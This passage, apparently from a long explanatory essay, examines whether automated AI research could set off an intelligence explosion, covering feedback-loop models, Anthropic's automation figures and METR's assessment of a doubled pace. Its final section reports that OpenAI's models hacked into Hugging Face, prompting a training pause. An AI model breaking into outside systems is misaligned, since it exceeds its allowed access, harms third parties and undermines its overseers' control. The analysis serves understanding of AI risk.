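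The dispute therefore depends partly on whether small experiments are informative enough. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms alone wouldn't solve this problem, because they would reduce the computation needed for experiments and for the largest runs by the same proportion. However, researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and better researchers might extend these predictions.

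Researchers restricted to small tests might also miss important ideas. They could have underestimated the transformer, the design behind modern language models, because it brings large gains when developers train it with a lot of computing power but relatively small gains with little.

Ho and Whitfill propose settling the question by experiment. Companies could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare what they discover. Others could test how often an algorithm that works in a small training run also works in a large one. Only a few organisations can afford the largest runs, so outsiders couldn't easily do this part.

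Two other constraints would remain even with plenty of computing power for experiments. Human-written text on the internet is growing too slowly to support the current rate of progress after 2028. AI research can partly avoid this shortage, because models can learn from their own attempts at tasks whose answers software can check, such as programming. In biology, checking answers may require slow laboratory work.

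Training runs can take three months or more, which also limits how short the generation time can get. Chan and colleagues say that continuing to improve the same model after its initial training might get around this limit, but that it is unclear how far this can go. Jones's model leaves out such waiting times. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many researchers would produce infinite progress almost immediately in the model, though in reality they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

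### Tasks that only people can do

The calculations so far assume that AI does all of the research. In Tadepalli's model, people always do some of it, though their share keeps shrinking. Efficiency and capability therefore both have to improve fast enough, and each has its own ratio that must exceed 1. The condition on efficiency is the same as before, because the same chips have to supply more and more labour. The condition on capability is that people's share of the tasks shrinks quickly enough not to hold up the rest.

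Tadepalli estimates the ratio for capability from METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to that length and that only people can do longer ones. Based on the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the length automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The calculation includes only 46% of the growth in task length, because the rest came from more computing power.

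The resulting ratio is 3.45, well above the threshold, although the 95% range runs from 0.60 to 8.22. This supports the reply that human tasks needn't stop an explosion if automation advances fast enough. But the estimate assumes that a research task's difficulty is determined by its length. If AI struggles with a short task such as choosing a promising research question, completing longer tasks in METR's tests won't remove that bottleneck.

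Tadepalli's ratio for efficiency is only 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. It is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research staff, which grew about 2.4-fold a year. The efficiency figure combines four measurements that differ greatly. The last column of the table shows the ratio each would give alone.

| What the measurement covers | Efficiency growth per year | Ratio for efficiency |
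|---|---|---|
| Cost of running a language model at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing power to train a language model to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing power to train an image classifier to a fixed level | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Gains in language-model training that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

The last row comes from a study that retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. It accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 for everything else. If a fixed stock of chips allowed only gains that don't depend on scale, the loop would slow down very quickly. That is probably too pessimistic, since developers already train at a large scale and could still discover methods suited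 to it. But much of the historical gain may have depended on growth in computing power.

When Tadepalli draws values at random from the plausible range of each input, both ratios exceed 1 in 49% of cases. The efficiency ratio is lower in 80% of cases, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. An explosion occurs in none of the 20% of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the 20% with the fastest.

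Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and including it could lower the figure substantially.

### When better chips and a larger economy join the loop

A software explosion has to happen with a fixed stock of computing power. Over a longer period, AI could also help to design better chips, build more of them and earn the money to pay for them. Progress can then accelerate through better software and more computing power together, even if neither feedback loop is strong enough alone.

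Suppose AI does both software research and chip research, and r is 0.6 for each. Doubling the labour eventually raises software efficiency and chip performance by a factor of 2^0.6 each, or about 1.5. The supply of AI labour depends on the product of the two, which rises by a factor of 2^1.2, or about 2.3. That is more than the original doubling, so progress accelerates.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, analyse a network of sectors in which research in one makes research in others more productive. They add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes super-exponential if these effects together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to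 a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if tasks are automated fast enough.

The 5% is strikingly modest, but the simulation also assumes that software research is fully automated, which is much more demanding. Because of that assumption, the simulation can't be used to predict when the six years would begin. Its singularity is also a mathematical one, which a minimum generation time would rule out.

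Chips and factories also take longer to improve than software does, so a loop that includes them may be more likely to accelerate but slower to do so. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates a chance of about 50% that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress, compared with about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips. These estimates are judgements, but they fit the evidence that a shortage of computing power is among the most serious obstacles to a software explosion. Someone who rejects a software explosion for that reason could still expect a slower explosion once AI helps to make the chips.

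## What has been measured in AI laboratories so far

An intelligence explosion would be under way in AI research only if AI did much of the research, progress sped up as a result, and each gain in speed led to a larger one. A company could hand most of its research to AI just to save on salaries, without going any faster. It could also double its pace once and stay there, which would bring future advances forward without causing an explosion. The third condition, speed-ups that keep growing, is the hardest to measure.

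### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic published the most detailed figures in September 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced measures of how much of Anthropic's research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

To measure the share of research done by AI, it built a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research institute, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person is involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up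 from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that AI systems may be poor judges of work done by AI and that laboratories have no standard method for measuring this. The 26% figure therefore can't be compared with another company's. The rise since February is more informative, if Anthropic rated both months the same way.

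The index doesn't measure speed. If its shares correspond to working time, and Claude did its 26% instantly while everything else took as long as before, Amdahl's law implies that the work as a whole would go 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would also require the other 74% to go about 1.5 times as fast.

AI has taken over more of the programming than of any other work. Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and human review of that code has become the bottleneck. Kwa, a researcher at METR, examined what a rise in code output implies for research. If half of researchers' time used to go into work other than code, and every result needs both in fixed proportions, research output could at most double even if writing code took no time. So if a company produces several times as much code as before, either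 it has found ways to replace other work with code or some of the extra code is worth less. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

Counts of agents are also hard to interpret. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. OpenAI reported in September that its research organisation ran agents for a total of 3.1 workdays for every day a person worked. Li and colleagues point out that this figure measures activity, not effective research labour. If an agent spends three days on a useless experiment, all three days count. OpenAI also notes in its report that computing power increased and that people still steered the work.

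Even finished results need checking. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, and a day later withdrew three because of a sign error.

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is much worse at choosing which goals to pursue. The essay also reports quick progress on the first kind of work. On a benchmark where an AI system has to reproduce a published paper's results from the data behind it, success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. If AI remains poor at choosing goals, people will have to keep doing that part, which will limit how fast the rest can go.

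### Whether AI progress has become faster

METR's measure of task length is the best-known outside record of progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and some described the systems of the time as capable of software tasks of one or two hours. By June 2026, METR had found that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours. That would be three or four doublings in less than a year, though the interviewees' figure was rough.

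In an explosion, each doubling would take less time than the last. METR's tests can no longer show clearly whether that is happening, because 16 hours was near the upper end of what they could measure without new tasks. METR's capability update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

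Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability. Three of them were best described by two straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the ordinary models. Several other accelerating curves also fitted these measures well, so Epoch couldn't determine the growth rate precisely. It found no acceleration in the fourth measure.

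A change from one straight line to a steeper one is a single speed-up. Epoch notes that at about the same time as this change, developers had begun to use more computing power when models answered questions and to rely more on reinforcement learning. People could have made these changes without help from AI, so even a doubling of the pace is weak evidence of a feedback loop unless other evidence links it to AI's own contribution.

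A total can also accelerate when none of its parts does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives the example of the leading AI companies' combined revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and the total sped up because Anthropic's share of it rose. A trend line through the best AI model at each date can steepen for the same reason, if a company that was already improving faster takes the lead.

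### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from inside one company, Anthropic, where METR staff worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on computing power and staffing, and they interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic let METR use its models for free, but METR took no payment.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The next table compares METR's estimates, including ranges reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its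 Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's models, with newer unreleased ones added | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

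The lower figure for all developers casts doubt on the 1.9. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. It also lists reasons its own figure may be too high, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. But the figure could soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

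The released models alone don't show whether Mythos Preview was a one-off jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the steeper trend. This is a good argument against a one-off jump, but it relies on scores that outsiders can't reproduce, and a steeper trend could still be a single change of pace.

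Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than they would with an ordinary study. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions but thought it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

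### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration didn't result from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI would have made research about 1.7 times as fast. That fits Anthropic's risk report of August, in which the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, whereas METR compared it with an earlier period, so both could be right. METR nevertheless thought the public version of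 the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In September, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

Employees give much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

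METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because faster individuals don't make a whole company equally fast. By Amdahl's law, a twelvefold speed-up of individual work would only double the overall pace if 45% of the process, such as waiting for training runs, didn't speed up at all. The employees could still be right about their own tasks, although people tend to judge their own speed-ups badly. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

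The interviews are more useful for understanding how AI helps. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The speed-up so far is therefore evidence about people working with AI, and doesn't test what would happen if AI did the research without them.

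### Whether each speed-up leads to a larger one

If research now runs at twice its old pace, very different futures could still follow. Which one does depends on how much faster research becomes with each additional unit of progress, where one unit is a year's worth of progress at the old pace.

| If every two years' worth of progress | Pace after 2 more | Pace after 4 more | Pace after 6 more | Time for those 6 |
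|---|---|---|---|---|
| doubles the pace | 4 | 8 | 16 | 1.3 years |
| adds 1 to the pace | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.8 years |
| leaves the pace at 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 years |

If the doubling in the top row continued forever, the pace would become infinite after about 1.4 years. In the middle row, the pace would keep rising but stay finite at every date. In the bottom row, it would not rise any further. All three rows start from the doubling that METR reports, but METR's estimate is too uncertain to show whether the pace is now rising, or how quickly.

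METR instead looked for bottlenecks. It found no sign that a shortage of new algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would stop progress within the next 12 months, and it concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. This is directly relevant to the dispute over whether a shortage of computing power for experiments could halt a software explosion. But the evaluators changed their minds several times as they got more detailed information, and said they weren't confident in their final view. Anthropic redacted their analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part of the assessment most relevant to an explosion.

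There is also a hint about the generation time, which is how long one trip round the feedback loop takes. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. A gap of a month or two between models would be a very short generation time. However, the training runs may have overlapped, and a model counts as a new generation in Ord's sense only if the previous model helped to build it.

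More frequent measurements would help detect acceleration. Li and colleagues devised a test to tell steady from accelerating progress. If improvements are an eighth as large but arrive eight times as often, the test needs about four times as many of them, so it takes roughly half as long. Benchmark scores for a few models a year are a coarse record by this standard. The test also requires knowing the original pace of progress, which METR suspects it may have underestimated.

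Mowshowitz thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd's projection from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The two published values of the automation index are compatible with almost any date for reaching 100%. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches it in early 2028. An exponential curve through the same points would have reached it in November 2026, which evidently didn't happen. A value of 100% would mean only that Claude led all of the work under human supervision.

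Mowshowitz's stronger point is that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If METR's estimate is right, informed people underestimated the first stage of the loop. That is a reason to distrust confident predictions that the loop will fizzle out, though it doesn't guarantee that later stages will also exceed expectations.

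According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described three possible scenarios. In the first, progress stalls, which the company considers unlikely. In the second, AI makes research far more efficient while people still choose the direction of research. The third is full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic placed itself in the second scenario, with human code review already a bottleneck.

### What AI researchers expect

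Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The team found them through papers on recursive self-improvement, conference workshops and personal recommendations. Severin Field, the first author, was the only person who sorted the answers into themes, and used Claude to help with the categories in the charts.

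Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected AI to progress from programming assistant to independent researcher. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth.

The main division was between companies and universities. Most researchers at the leading companies saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Participants explained this division in different ways. A researcher who had left one of the leading companies said that people inside the laboratories had repeatedly seen sceptical arguments turn out to be false. Some participants thought that people who already expected automated AI research were more likely to join these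 companies, and that companies that depend on investors have reason to exaggerate. A PhD student said that academics who raised the subject risked being seen as crackpots.

None of these explanations shows who is right. People at the companies have better information about unreleased models, but they have more to gain from the belief that those models will soon do research. The study can't show how common either opinion is, because its sample was small and not random.

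Participants agreed more about which abilities AI lacked. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what to research, and many expected deciding to be harder to automate. Two thought that generating ideas was easy but telling good ones from bad was hard. Anthropic described a similar weakness in Claude in June 2026, by which time Claude had become much better at programming. Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

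The definition the interviewers gave them may have hidden some disagreement. It described AI that improves "faster and better than the last time, resulting in exponential growth". Someone who expects exponential growth, where the percentage growth rate stays constant, and someone who expects that rate to keep rising could both accept this definition.

Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected them to release such models. The more common prediction already looks right, because METR's case a year later for acceleration at Anthropic rested partly on models the company hadn't released. Participants disagreed about whether governments should set red lines, fixed thresholds that would trigger a strong response, but almost all favoured more transparency. A forecasting researcher said the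 difficulty with red lines is that more concrete thresholds match the risk of an intelligence explosion less closely.

### Decisions to slow down in 2026

Chalmers thought that people's unwillingness to continue was the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion, and there were some cases of this in 2026. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked into Hugging Face. On 12 September, after the July appeal to governments by more than 1,100 researchers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI also urged a slower pace, while President Trump rejected the idea of new rules and called fears about the technology "a hoax".

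OpenAI's pause shows that a company will interrupt training in response to a specific failure. It is weaker evidence that companies would give up a lead to prevent an explosion. METR's assessment continued for almost seven weeks after Amodei's essay, and when it ended, Anthropic was still improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic has called for a global mechanism that would let companies verifiably slow down or pause, and it expects its automation figures to change if companies coordinate on a slower pace.
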